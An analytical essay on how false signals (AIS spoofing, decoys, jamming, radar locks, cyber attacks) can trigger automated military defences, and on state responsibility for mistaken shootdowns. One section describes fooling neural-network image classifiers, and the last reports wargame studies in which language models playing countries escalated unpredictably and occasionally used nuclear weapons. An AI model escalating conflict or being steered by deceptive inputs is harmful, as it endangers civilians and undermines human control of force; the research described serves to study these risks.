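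Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, told Euronews (2021) that false AIS reports can come from faulty units that place ships in the Himalayas, from units that pass on manipulated GPS data, or from somebody inserting an invented voyage into the data that shore stations collect.

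In February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman identified a pattern in the false messages and searched a global database for it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that he found suspicious tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021. He could compare 15 of the vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same moment, and in every case there was no ship at the reported position. One image that should have shown a 100-metre American survey ship showed only two fishing trawlers. When the same 15 vessels were sending normal AIS messages, the images did show a ship in the right place. The other 80 or so cases are suspected but not confirmed.

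Some of the invented voyages looked like provocations. Confirmed and suspected false tracks put 11 warships from NATO and allied countries inside Russian territorial waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. In June 2021 the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate were tied up in Odesa, in view of a live webcam, while AIS showed them sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Four days later the *Defender* actually passed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Nobody has shown who made the false track, but Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, suspected it was a message to the two crews that someone was "ready for you".

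These tracks could hardly have caused a ship to fire. Shore stations reported them but satellites did not, and Global Fishing Watch judged that they did not directly affect collision avoidance at sea. A captain nearby would therefore probably have seen nothing false on the display. The tracks were better suited to misleading a distant headquarters or the public, and Global Fishing Watch warned that such a track could be used to justify attacking a ship.

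An American blockade of Iran has made false identities at sea more dangerous. On 22 November 2026 a large Iranian tanker called the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking websites, and by the next day it had apparently sailed past the US Navy. The ship had no registration number and no earlier voyages, and analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) thought it probably did not exist. US forces enforcing the blockade had by then disabled five merchant ships and turned back nearly 150, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026). Under the same advisory, ships are expected to keep AIS on unless a security threat prevents it. The advisory also notes that Iranian forces put particular pressure on ships that do, so a tanker that turns AIS off may be running the blockade or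 hiding from Iran.

### Decoys, false echoes and IFF

A decoy is a real object that resembles a more important one to a sensor. The chaff that drew the *Jarrett*'s gun towards the *Missouri* was a decoy, and so is the US Air Force's MALD, a small missile that looks like a full-sized aircraft on radar. Some jammers create a similar effect without an object by sending back altered copies of the radar's pulses, which the radar processes as extra aircraft or missiles. A false target is more serious than a false position because it can satisfy every condition in a firing rule at once.

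Encryption makes a military IFF reply hard to imitate, and there is little public evidence that anyone has done so recently. Blocking the reply is easier, and a jammed transponder looks the same on the screen as a broken one. An opponent can also give crews a reason to switch IFF off. In the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device that triggered the IFF sets of German aircraft and homed in on the replies. A German pilot who turned his set off to avoid this could no longer identify himself by IFF to his own side's gunners.

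Civil transponder codes have no such protection. In September 2020 China's foreign ministry accused American reconnaissance planes of electronically impersonating other countries' civil aircraft more than 100 times that year. Whether or not that count is accurate, each such accusation makes a civil code weaker evidence that an aircraft is harmless, and airline passengers bear most of the added risk.

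The law of armed conflict allows much of this deception. Decoys, camouflage and false information are lawful ruses, so a drone may be built to look like a bomber. Pretending to be a civilian in order to get close and kill is perfidy, which is a war crime. A bomber therefore may not send an airliner's code to get within range and attack.

### Fooling image classifiers

Newer defences, especially against drones, use cameras and neural networks to identify objects. An opponent can try to make such a network miss an attacker or label something harmless as a threat.

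A group at MIT achieved the second of these in 2018 with a 3D-printed turtle. The researchers covered it with a pattern designed for one particular image classifier, whose internal workings they knew. In 100 photographs from different angles, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. In 2020, researchers at the Dutch defence institute TNO found that patterned patches could stop a standard detector from finding parked aircraft in aerial photographs, but they added the patches digitally rather than to a real aircraft. Others have fooled networks that identify military vehicles in radar images, mostly by changing the image after the radar had collected it, which an enemy in the field could not easily do.

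*Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre's 2023 book, describes the least technical test, which is perhaps also the most worrying. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. All eight Marines who then tried to reach it undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. This was one small trial of an experimental system, but the Marines knew nothing about the network's code and only had to behave unlike the people in its training data.

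Defenders can train a network on deceptive images as well as ordinary ones. When another MIT group did this in 2017, using small photographs of ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes and ships, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A weapon trained this way might be harder to fool but make more mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it. Many other defences have not lasted. In 2018 researchers examined nine newly published ones and defeated six completely and a seventh in part.

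Most of these attacks do not apply to air defence, because Aegis and Phalanx classify objects largely by how they move, and paint cannot disguise a missile's speed. This kind of deception is a much greater risk with slow drones, whether it hides a real one or makes something harmless look like one, because a slow drone's movement reveals so little that the defence has to rely on its appearance.

### What an opponent can gain

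The simplest reason to provoke defensive fire is to make the defender waste ammunition. In 1982 Israel flew decoy drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon. The crews turned on their radars and fired, which revealed their positions and emptied launchers before the real strike arrived. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, many of them cheap decoys made of foam and plywood, and NATO fighters shot some of them down with missiles that cost many times more than the drones.

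Suppose a ship carries 40 interceptors and fires two at each target, so it can engage 20 targets. If ten missiles arrive alone, it can engage them all and have half its interceptors left. If they arrive with 20 convincing decoys, it can engage only 20 of the 30 objects, and on average it will leave more than three real missiles unengaged.

An opponent may also want the defender to stop believing its alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 tracks, an alarm meant a 4.7% chance of attack, and the crew should fire when that chance is above about 1%. If the opponent adds 8,000 fake attacks, each as likely as a real one to set off the alarm, the number of alarms rises from 2,097 to 10,017. Only 99 of them are real, as before, so the chance that any one alarm is real drops just below the threshold. The same formula, applied to the same alarm, then favours holding fire even during a real attack.

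The objection to this calculation is that it treats a shot at nothing as equal to a shot at an airliner. If the fakes are only echoes over an empty sea, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor but harms no one, so the crew should keep firing until interceptors run short. Fakes do the most damage when real civilians are mixed in with them.

An opponent might gain most from provoking a mistaken shot at a neutral or an ally, as Senator Gallego warned. The closest known case is disputed. In September 2018 a Syrian missile aimed at Israeli jets destroyed a Russian Il-20 surveillance plane and killed 15 people. Russia accused the Israeli pilots of using its plane as cover. Israel denied this, saying its jets had already left, and blamed careless Syrian fire. Even by Russia's account, nobody sent a false signal, and the Israeli pilots would have needed only a rough idea of how a Syrian battery would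 respond.

Keeping the firing rule secret gives limited protection, since an opponent can approach repeatedly and observe when the defender reacts. More automatic responses are more consistent, so the opponent learns more about the rule from each approach.

The American rules also address this danger when US forces are the ones sending the deceptive signals. Under the instruction that the Department of Defense released, regional commanders may plan tactical deception on their own authority, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviews any plan that "could be interpreted as demonstrating hostile intent" or could significantly affect a country that is not its target. The instruction also defines information operations to include corrupting an adversary's "human and automated decision-making". Deceiving an enemy's automatic weapons is therefore an ordinary military task for the United States,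 and presumably for its opponents.

### Interference meant for someone else

Most navigation interference is probably not meant to provoke fire. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost GPS as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. It failed to land, Russian air defence missiles exploded near it, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The jamming was almost certainly aimed at the drones. How much it contributed to the missile fire is unclear, but it kept the airliner circling without reliable navigation in airspace that Russian crews were defending.

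Jamming can also push a weapon off course. In August 2025 a drone crashed in Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian interference had diverted from a target in Russia. Such a drone would have looked like an attack to a NATO battery tracking it, though no one had decided to attack Estonia.

The motive for interference is hard to establish even afterwards. From 21 to 23 November 2026, satellite navigation failed on an unusual scale around Stockholm, Gotland, Helsinki and Tallinn. Sweden's transport agency found no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm, but it would not blame another state without specific evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). That weekend, drones attacked a Russian cargo ship, the *Sparta II*, near the island of Hogland in the Gulf of Finland. Russia had been jamming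 GPS in the Baltic since at least the summer because it feared Ukrainian drones, and the jamming also disrupted navigation on civilian ships, according to 24 Канал's *Россия блокирует сигнал GPS в Балтийском море* (2026). The November interference could therefore have been defensive, but Johannes Riber, a Danish naval officer and researcher, considered Russia the main suspect and thought it might be showing its strength to Sweden and its neighbours.

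Hogland is some 500 kilometres from Stockholm, so protecting one ship there does not easily explain the trouble over the Swedish capital. Another transmitter may have been involved. Katola cites an analyst who suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. In the North Sea case, an expert pointed to a Russian warship, but Wallenrud notes that the technical data could not link the ship to the interference.

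A watch officer cannot wait for this kind of inquiry. Accidental and deliberate interference look the same on the display, and under the standing rules the officer must judge whether the facts indicate an imminent attack, whatever the sender intended. The sender's intent matters more for prevention. A state that jams only to stop drones can warn airlines and its neighbours beforehand with little disadvantage to itself, while a state that wants to provoke a mistaken shot has strong reason not to.

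### When jamming is hostile

Jamming can impede a mission, but under the SROE, impeding a mission is a hostile act only when it involves force, and the released definitions do not specify whether a radio signal counts as force. In the enclosure on information operations, everything under the electronic warfare heading is blacked out.

One sensible approach is to judge jamming by its likely effects. Blinding an aircraft's navigation as it lands in fog could kill its crew, so it resembles force much more than disrupting a ship's satellite television does. Jamming alone is weak evidence of hostile *intent*. If GPS fails for 90 hours in a month and no attack follows, the next failure is almost no evidence of an attack. Jamming a ship's fire-control radar while an unidentified aircraft flies towards it is much stronger evidence, because an attacker would have an obvious reason to do this.

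The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a gentler procedure in their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. If one side's forces detected harmful interference with their command networks and believed that the other side's forces nearby were causing it, they could inform those forces by radio. Forces that confirmed they were responsible had to stop the interference. This procedure works only if the two sides can still communicate and the side responsible is willing to admit it.

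### When a radar lock is hostile

A fire-control radar follows one target closely enough to guide a weapon to it. Locking on is a normal step before firing, but it harms nobody by itself and can also be a threat, a training exercise or a mistake.

Japan has protested about several radar locks. On 30 January 2013 a Chinese frigate reportedly locked its radar on to a Japanese destroyer, which RSIS (2013), a Singapore research school, described as a potential escalation in a dispute that had mostly involved coastguards. In December 2018 Japan's defence minister accused a South Korean destroyer of locking on to a patrol plane and called it "an extremely dangerous act", according to Shephard Media's *Japan rebukes S. Korea for weapons radar lock on military aircraft*. OODA Loop reported that South Korea denied using the ship's targeting radar and said it had used a different one.

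The most recent case occurred south-east of Okinawa on 6 December 2025. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025), fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* intermittently directed radar at Japanese F-15s sent to watch them, from 16:32 to 16:35 and again from 18:37 to 19:08. China's navy called the account "completely inconsistent with the facts" (AFP, *Tokyo says Chinese jets locked radar onto Japan fighters*, 2025), and Beijing said that using a search radar in training was normal.

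Much of the argument is about what the radar was doing, which modern radars make harder to establish. Older fighters usually had to stop searching and hold the beam on one aircraft to lock on, and the target's warning receiver could recognise this. Many modern radars can search and track several targets almost at once. The Aviationist's *Chinese J-15s ‘Lock On’ JASDF F-15s Near Okinawa* (2025) observes that this blurs the line between routine tracking and a threat. Software that treated every suspected lock as the start of an attack would therefore sometimes respond to an ordinary search.

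NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, considers fire-control illumination a "sign of hostile intent" and regards the half-hour duration of the second incident as especially serious. The duration did make the incident especially serious as a provocation, but it was also evidence against an imminent attack. A pilot who means to shoot has little reason to hold a lock for 31 minutes, so an attack became less likely with each minute that passed without a missile.

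The Japanese pilots did not fire. In the 1990s American and British aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones over Iraq often attacked radars that had locked on to them. Iraq had been shooting at those patrols, so a lock there was much stronger evidence of an attack than it was in the Japanese case. States can agree that a lock is dangerous and still disagree about what response it permits, since American and NATO rules treat hostile intent differently. The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which China, Japan and the United States accepted, advises captains not to point fire-control radars at ships or aircraft they meet. The code is not binding and does not specify how the other crew may respond.

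### Cyberattacks and third parties

Shooting down a missile ends the danger no matter who launched it. Automatically striking back at the apparent source of a cyberattack, however, requires identifying the attacker, because attackers routinely work through other people's machines.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was responsible. Investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been coaching them. An automatic counterattack on the apparent source would have hit a company in a friendly country.

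The US rules for information operations partly address this problem. The legible steps in response to a hostile act are identifying its source and taking actions that affect "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally using generally accepted protocols". An intermediary system is presumably a third party's computer that the attacker is using, so the rules allow brief, minimal interference with an innocent owner's machine. Peacetime offensive operations that would affect foreign safety or navigational devices need the secretary of defence's approval.

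In 2011 General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, said that the Pentagon and others were still working "to come up with the standing rules of engagement" for cyberspace, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could block attacks and fire back automatically. He warned that someone in China could make an attack look Russian, and that the United States might then hit a Russian hospital.

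Automatically blocking hostile traffic is much easier to justify than automatic retaliation, because a mistaken block may cut off a legitimate user but can be undone. The same distinction applies to jamming at sea. A ship can change frequency without knowing who is jamming it, but a missile that homes in on the jammer will hit whatever is carrying the transmitter, which could be a decoy or a civilian vessel.

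### The rules for space

The enclosure on space operations deals most directly with uncertain triggers. A satellite may stop transmitting because of a fault, a solar storm, a collision with debris or an attack, and usually nobody can inspect it. Before using force, commanders must therefore consider whether they can get useful and timely information about the condition of satellites, and whether they can predict how their weapons would affect other satellites.

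Commanders should prefer reversible effects and, as far as practicable, avoid actions that could escalate hostilities or interfere with another country's ability to detect missile launches. The second limit is probably there because a nuclear power whose warning satellites suddenly fail may conclude that an attack has begun. But a commander needs no permission under this enclosure to protect a satellite passively by moving it, turning it or switching it off.

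The same order of steps would suit most false signals on Earth, as long as there is time to follow it. A missile 30 seconds away leaves no time to assess what anyone knows, but a GPS failure, a radar lock or a suspicious AIS track usually does. The enclosure does not cover the most common of these, GPS failure, because its definition of a space asset excludes widely distributed terminals such as GPS receivers. A ship whose GPS is jammed therefore falls under the rules for sea, air, land or information operations, and the released text of those rules contains no general preference for reversible effects.

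## What follows a mistaken engagement

After a ship shoots down the wrong aircraft, its government has to account for the shot and the victims' government has to decide how to respond, even if the watch officer never learns whether a false signal was deliberate. If the law excuses an honest error, the victims' government has weaker grounds for demanding compensation.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

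A state is responsible under international law for an act that counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations. The first condition is rarely in doubt after a shootdown. Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (2026), on the Azerbaijan Airlines jet that Russian missiles damaged near Grozny, explains that soldiers' acts count as the state's even if they broke their duties. The firing on flight 752 therefore counts as Iran's act, even though the operator fired without an order.

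The second condition is harder to apply. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent, as a Just Security article on Russian drones over Europe notes, so whether intent matters depends on the particular rule. The UN Charter prohibits force between states, and its self-defence exception does not provide for a state that wrongly believes it is under attack.

On a strict reading, such a state has broken the law however careful it was. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* takes this view and notes that the UN International Law Commission's standard list of circumstances that excuse a breach does not include mistake. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in 2003, when it called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective" in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

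The oldest precedent is from 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international inquiry found the firing unjustifiable but did not condemn the admiral's professional ability, and Russia paid compensation. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) reads the result as "absolute" liability. That may go too far, because most of the commissioners also criticized the fleet for firing longer than they thought necessary.

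Other lawyers would excuse a reasonable error. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, says a state's decision to defend itself should be judged by the information available at the time. Marko Milanovic, who has written the fullest treatment of the question, tentatively accepts an honest and reasonable mistake as an excuse, but only for on-the-spot reactions made with no time to deliberate, as Webster's test requires. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) examines how a mistake can preclude responsibility, either on its own or within an existing defence.

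Olivier Corten, a Belgian scholar of the law on force, goes further and argues that states do not treat a mistaken military act as a prohibited use of force. When Swiss artillery accidentally shelled Liechtenstein in 1968, for example, nobody invoked the UN Charter. The incident is weak evidence for his view, since a state may have many reasons not to accuse a friendly neighbour of aggression. Ian Brownlie, a British authority on the same subject, feared that requiring intent would create loopholes.

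Part of the disagreement is about what effect an excuse would have. Vidmar applies criminal law's distinction between justification and excuse to the use of force. A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves it wrongful but relieves the actor of blame. Treating a reasonable mistake as an excuse has the advantage of letting a state deny bad faith after a shootdown without telling the families that killing their relatives was lawful. It also fits the commission's articles, which leave open whether compensation is owed even when a recognised circumstance excuses a breach.

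### The commander's position

An individual may not be criminally liable for a mistaken engagement even if the state has broken the law. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact rules out guilt if it removes the mental element of the crime. An operator who honestly believes an airliner is a missile does not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief is careless. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing Likely a Violation of International Humanitarian Law* accordingly argues that Iran probably broke the law of armed conflict by shooting down flight 752, but that the shootdown was not a war crime.

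In *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), Hathaway and Khan think this leaves too much unpunished. They begin with the October 2015 American airstrikes on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 of its personnel but found no war crime, because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Hathaway and Khan would extend legal responsibility to recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk.

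Recklessness would be a useful standard for automated defences. It would cover a captain who knowingly took a risk by leaving a weapon in automatic mode after learning that the ship's IFF was faulty, but not one whose IFF failed without warning. However, the standard could discourage officers from asking about faults unless it covered those who deliberately avoided finding out.

### A shot fired on last week's settings

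Suppose a captain approves a ship's firing settings on Monday, when no civil aircraft are flying nearby. On Wednesday a neighbouring country reopens an air route, and the notice reaches fleet headquarters but not the ship. On Thursday night the watch officer switches the weapon to automatic, and it shoots down an airliner on the reopened route.

On the strict reading, the state is responsible for a mistaken engagement whatever anyone believed. If a reasonable mistake is an excuse, someone has to identify the reasonable belief. But when a captain switches on an automated gun ten minutes before it fires, nobody has formed a belief about the particular aircraft it fires at.

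Here too it is better to judge the state as of the moment of the shot, since judging it by what the captain knew on Monday would reward it for failing to pass on the notice. The test would then be whether leaving the weapon on was reasonable given what the state's forces knew or should have told one another. In this case it was not, because headquarters had held the notice for a day.

The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing that they were about to set off a bomb by remote control. The three had no bomb with them. The court accepted that the soldiers held this belief honestly and for good reasons, and did not find their actions unlawful in themselves. It still held the state responsible, by ten votes to nine, because those who planned the operation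 had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The case concerned human rights law, which has different tests from the law on force between states, but it shows that a court can excuse the person who fires and still find fault with the planning.

The same reasoning limits Milanovic's excuse, which he would allow when there was no time to deliberate. The gun may have fired within seconds, but its settings were approved in advance and had been open to review since Monday. The state could plausibly claim the excuse for a surprise, such as a friendly aircraft whose transponder failed a minute earlier, but not for a fault in the settings that it had days to find.

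*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the state always remains responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon through the commander who authorises its use. It attributes the difficulty of assigning responsibility to old gaps in the law of armed conflict rather than to AI, including the unclear legal effect of mistakes. This seems right for states, but individuals may still escape blame. In the example, headquarters knew about the route, the captain knew the settings, and the watch officer knew the weapon was on, but no one knew all three. The state can be responsible for their combined failure even if none of them was reckless.

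### Iran Air 655 in court

Eight days after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, the White House gave its legal position in *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1988). The statement called the ship's conduct "justifiable defensive actions" and offered money *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting a legal duty to pay, to the victims' families and not to governments. According to briefing notes from the time, published by the Reagan Library (2024), the offer rested on the principles that a state owes nothing for harm incidental to a lawful use of force, must pay if the use of force was unlawful or grossly negligent, and may pay voluntarily in any case.

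Iran took the matter to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Its governing council found that the shootdown was an accident caused by misidentification and rejected Iran's requests. According to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran sued in May 1989, relying on the Chicago Convention (the founding treaty of civil aviation) and the Montreal Convention (which covers attacks on aircraft).

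Iran's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990) argued that a state could not dismiss shooting down an airliner as "a mere accident". Much of its argument was about whether the error was reasonable. The *Vincennes* had the airline timetable on board, and although the airliner left late, the ship destroyed it within the period when it was due to be crossing the Gulf. Iran also argued that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired, which would weaken a claim of self-defence. It accused the United States of a double standard because the United States had condemned other countries' shootdowns as international crimes.

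The United States replied that it had acted in self-defence, that Iran had not tried to negotiate, and that the Montreal Convention did not apply to armed forces. Iran (1992) answered that the United States had refused to deal with the Iranian government about compensation, and that negotiation was therefore pointless.

The court never ruled on any of this. In August 1994, a month before hearings were due to start, the two governments asked for a postponement to negotiate, and they settled in February 1996. Under the *Settlement Agreement* between the United States and Iran, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. According to an Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal document (1996), the rest settled other disputes, and the total included money left over in existing accounts. The agreement records American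 "deep regret" but no admission of liability, and it bars anyone from using it as a legal precedent.

By comparison, Iraq paid $27.3 million in 1989 for the 37 sailors it had killed aboard the *Stark*, or nearly $740,000 each. The Navy punished nobody for shooting down the airliner, though it had reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend his ship.

### The cases over flight 752

Thirty years after its complaint against the United States, Iran shot down flight 752. Its armed forces first denied that a missile had hit the plane, then admitted it after three days. In 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the missile unit to ten years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim.

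Few of the families accepted this as justice. A letter to Iran, available from the Abdorrahman Boroumand Center, an Iranian human rights group, criticised "the lack of independent and credible investigations and prosecutions". An Ontario judge ruled in 2021 that the launch had been an intentional act of terrorism, and later awarded C$107 million to relatives of six victims. Iran did not defend that case, so nobody challenged the evidence of intent in court. The ruling also conflicts with the Canadian forensic team's finding of no sign that the shootdown was planned.

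Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which all lost citizens or residents on Flight PS752, are pursuing Iran through two treaties. *Chronology of Justice*, by the victims' families' group PS752 Justice, records that the four states requested arbitration under the Montreal Convention in December 2022 and went to the International Court of Justice after the six months allowed for arranging it had passed. The convention covers people who destroy aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", so an honest mistake is a strong defence to the central charge. The states also complain about how Iran investigated and prosecuted those responsible.

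Their other case is better suited to a mistaken engagement. In January 2024 they complained to ICAO's council that Iran had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article does not mention intent, but it preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, so a claim of self-defence would raise the question of mistake again.

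The council rejected Iran's objections to its jurisdiction in March 2025, by 21 votes to 4 with 8 abstentions. Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025) asks the International Court of Justice to overturn that decision and has paused the council's case. Iran says that its forces shot the airliner down "in error" and without authorisation, and that it broke neither treaty. The four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026), with jurisdiction still in dispute more than six years after the shootdown.

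Iran had relied on the same article against the United States in 1990. Both countries have therefore called a mistaken shootdown unlawful when another state fired, and denied liability when they fired themselves. States' statements about mistakes follow their interests so closely that it is hard to tell what they believe the law to be.

The BESA Center's *International Law and the Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* concludes that international law has very few remedies for mistakes, but considers Iran's liability more severe because the country left its airspace open that night. Officials knew that their air defences were on alert and had hours to make the one decision needed to close the airspace. A test limited to the operator's last few seconds would miss this failure.

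The families have achieved one practical change. In March 2026 ICAO's council amended its rules on accident investigations to deal with conflicts of interest, such as a state investigating an aircraft that its own forces shot down. The change takes effect in November 2028.

### How an error could become a war

If a government believes that a mistaken shot was deliberate, it may shoot back. Scharre, who described the Aegis demonstration, warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In that crash, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% and back up again within an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the power to halt both of two opposing fleets.

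A simple model shows what such a chain would need. Let r be the average number of further shots that each shot triggers from the other side's automatic weapons. If r is below 1, the expected total, counting the first shot, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If each shot provokes an average of r further shots, one mistaken shot leads on average to a total of about 1.1 shots when r is 0.1 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out. If each response takes ten seconds and leaders need ten minutes to intervene, there is time for 60 successive responses.

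For a last-ditch gun, r should be close to zero. Each side's gun fires at objects coming towards its own ship, so nothing should trigger either gun to fire at the other ship. A weapon that automatically strikes the source of an attack is far more dangerous because each of its shots is an attack that the other side may answer. The American exemption from senior review covers weapons that "intercept" attacks on a base or vessel. Automatic retaliation against the launcher does not fit that description, though a commander may order retaliation separately.

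So a flash war is unlikely if both sides automate only interception. Slower escalation is still possible if a machine fires by mistake and people respond in ways that make the situation worse.

### What leaders have done after errors

| Case | The error | What leaders did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Russian fleet fired on British trawlers | Britain readied its fleet, then accepted an inquiry |
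| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | US destroyers fired at contacts that were probably false | The United States bombed North Vietnam |
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Iraqi pilot hit a neutral frigate | The United States accepted Iraq's apology |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | US cruiser shot down an airliner | Iran went to the UN and to court |
| Il-20, 2018 | Syrian missile hit a Russian plane | Russia blamed Israel and sent Syria better missiles |
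| Przewodów, 2022 | Missile, probably Ukrainian air defence, killed two people in Poland | NATO waited for evidence and did not respond with force |

The usual response was restraint, but some incidents had political consequences. Just Security reports that Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states, possibly because of Russian jamming, and that one such incident in May 2026 led Latvia's defence minister and prime minister to resign. It did not lead to fighting with Russia or Ukraine.

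Governments may also play an incident down. After one clash with Iranian boats in the late 1980s, the American president wrote to Congress that US forces had acted in self-defence and that "we regard this incident as closed" (letter reproduced in War on the Rocks).

The victim of a mistaken engagement may believe it was deliberate. After the United States shot down Iran Air 655, many in Iran's leadership feared that the attack was a message that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side, according to Iran Times. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire within weeks. If fear of American intervention contributed to that decision, the misreading helped end the war. A stronger country with the same suspicion might have attacked first.

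The Gulf of Tonkin incident is the strongest evidence against trusting leaders to correct a machine's mistakes. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers fired for hours at radar and sonar contacts that they took for North Vietnamese torpedo boats. The officer in charge soon reported doubts, suggesting that weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts. President Lyndon Johnson's government had time to check, but it did not wait for an answer. Johnson ordered airstrikes within hours, and by 7 August Congress had authorised him to use force in South-East Asia.

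Six cases cannot establish how often errors lead to war, and famous near misses are easier to collect than small errors that became part of a larger conflict. In all six, people had hours or days before they had to respond, so the cases only show what leaders do when they have time. The argument about automation is that leaders might not have that time.

### The drone of June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. The shot seems to have been deliberate, though President Trump suggested that day that somebody "loose and stupid" might have fired by mistake.

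Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets for that night, then cancelled them. He wrote the next morning that he had stopped them ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that 150 people might die. He called this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". John Bolton, his national security adviser, had supported the strikes and thought cancelling them was a serious mistake. US officials told reporters that the military had instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian computers used to control missiles.

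About a day passed between the shootdown and the cancelled retaliatory strike. In that time officials could argue about where the drone had been, choose targets and estimate casualties, and Trump could change his mind. A system that automatically fired on any launcher that had shot down an American aircraft would have struck within minutes.

It probably helped that the aircraft shot down had no crew. The Iranian commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh said that his forces had held fire on a crewed American patrol plane nearby, with 35 people on board. Trump's reasoning about proportion would have been very different if they had shot that plane down. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, found that wargame players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. This supports the earlier argument for treating an uncrewed craft as equipment that a commander may decide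 to lose.

The dispute continued despite one night of restraint. Less than seven months later, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which set off the exchange that led to the loss of flight 752.

### Wargames with machines

No clash between automated forces is known to have started a war, so researchers have used war games to study how one could. The best-known early example is *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in an imagined future where AI and autonomous weapons were widespread, and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

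At one point, systems on autonomous settings used force without the human players intending it, in a situation nobody had foreseen. Players also changed the settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. This is risky because an opponent cannot easily see a software setting but may well see its effects.

The RAND report describes the study as exploratory. It relied on a single wargame, with no comparison game in which the same players used only conventional forces, and its designers had to imagine how future machines would behave. The game also predates the large language models that militaries now test as advisers, so its results are better read as an early warning than as a measurement.

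Later experiments used language models as the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. Because the results depend so heavily on the set-up, they reflect how people use a model more than a fixed tendency to fight.

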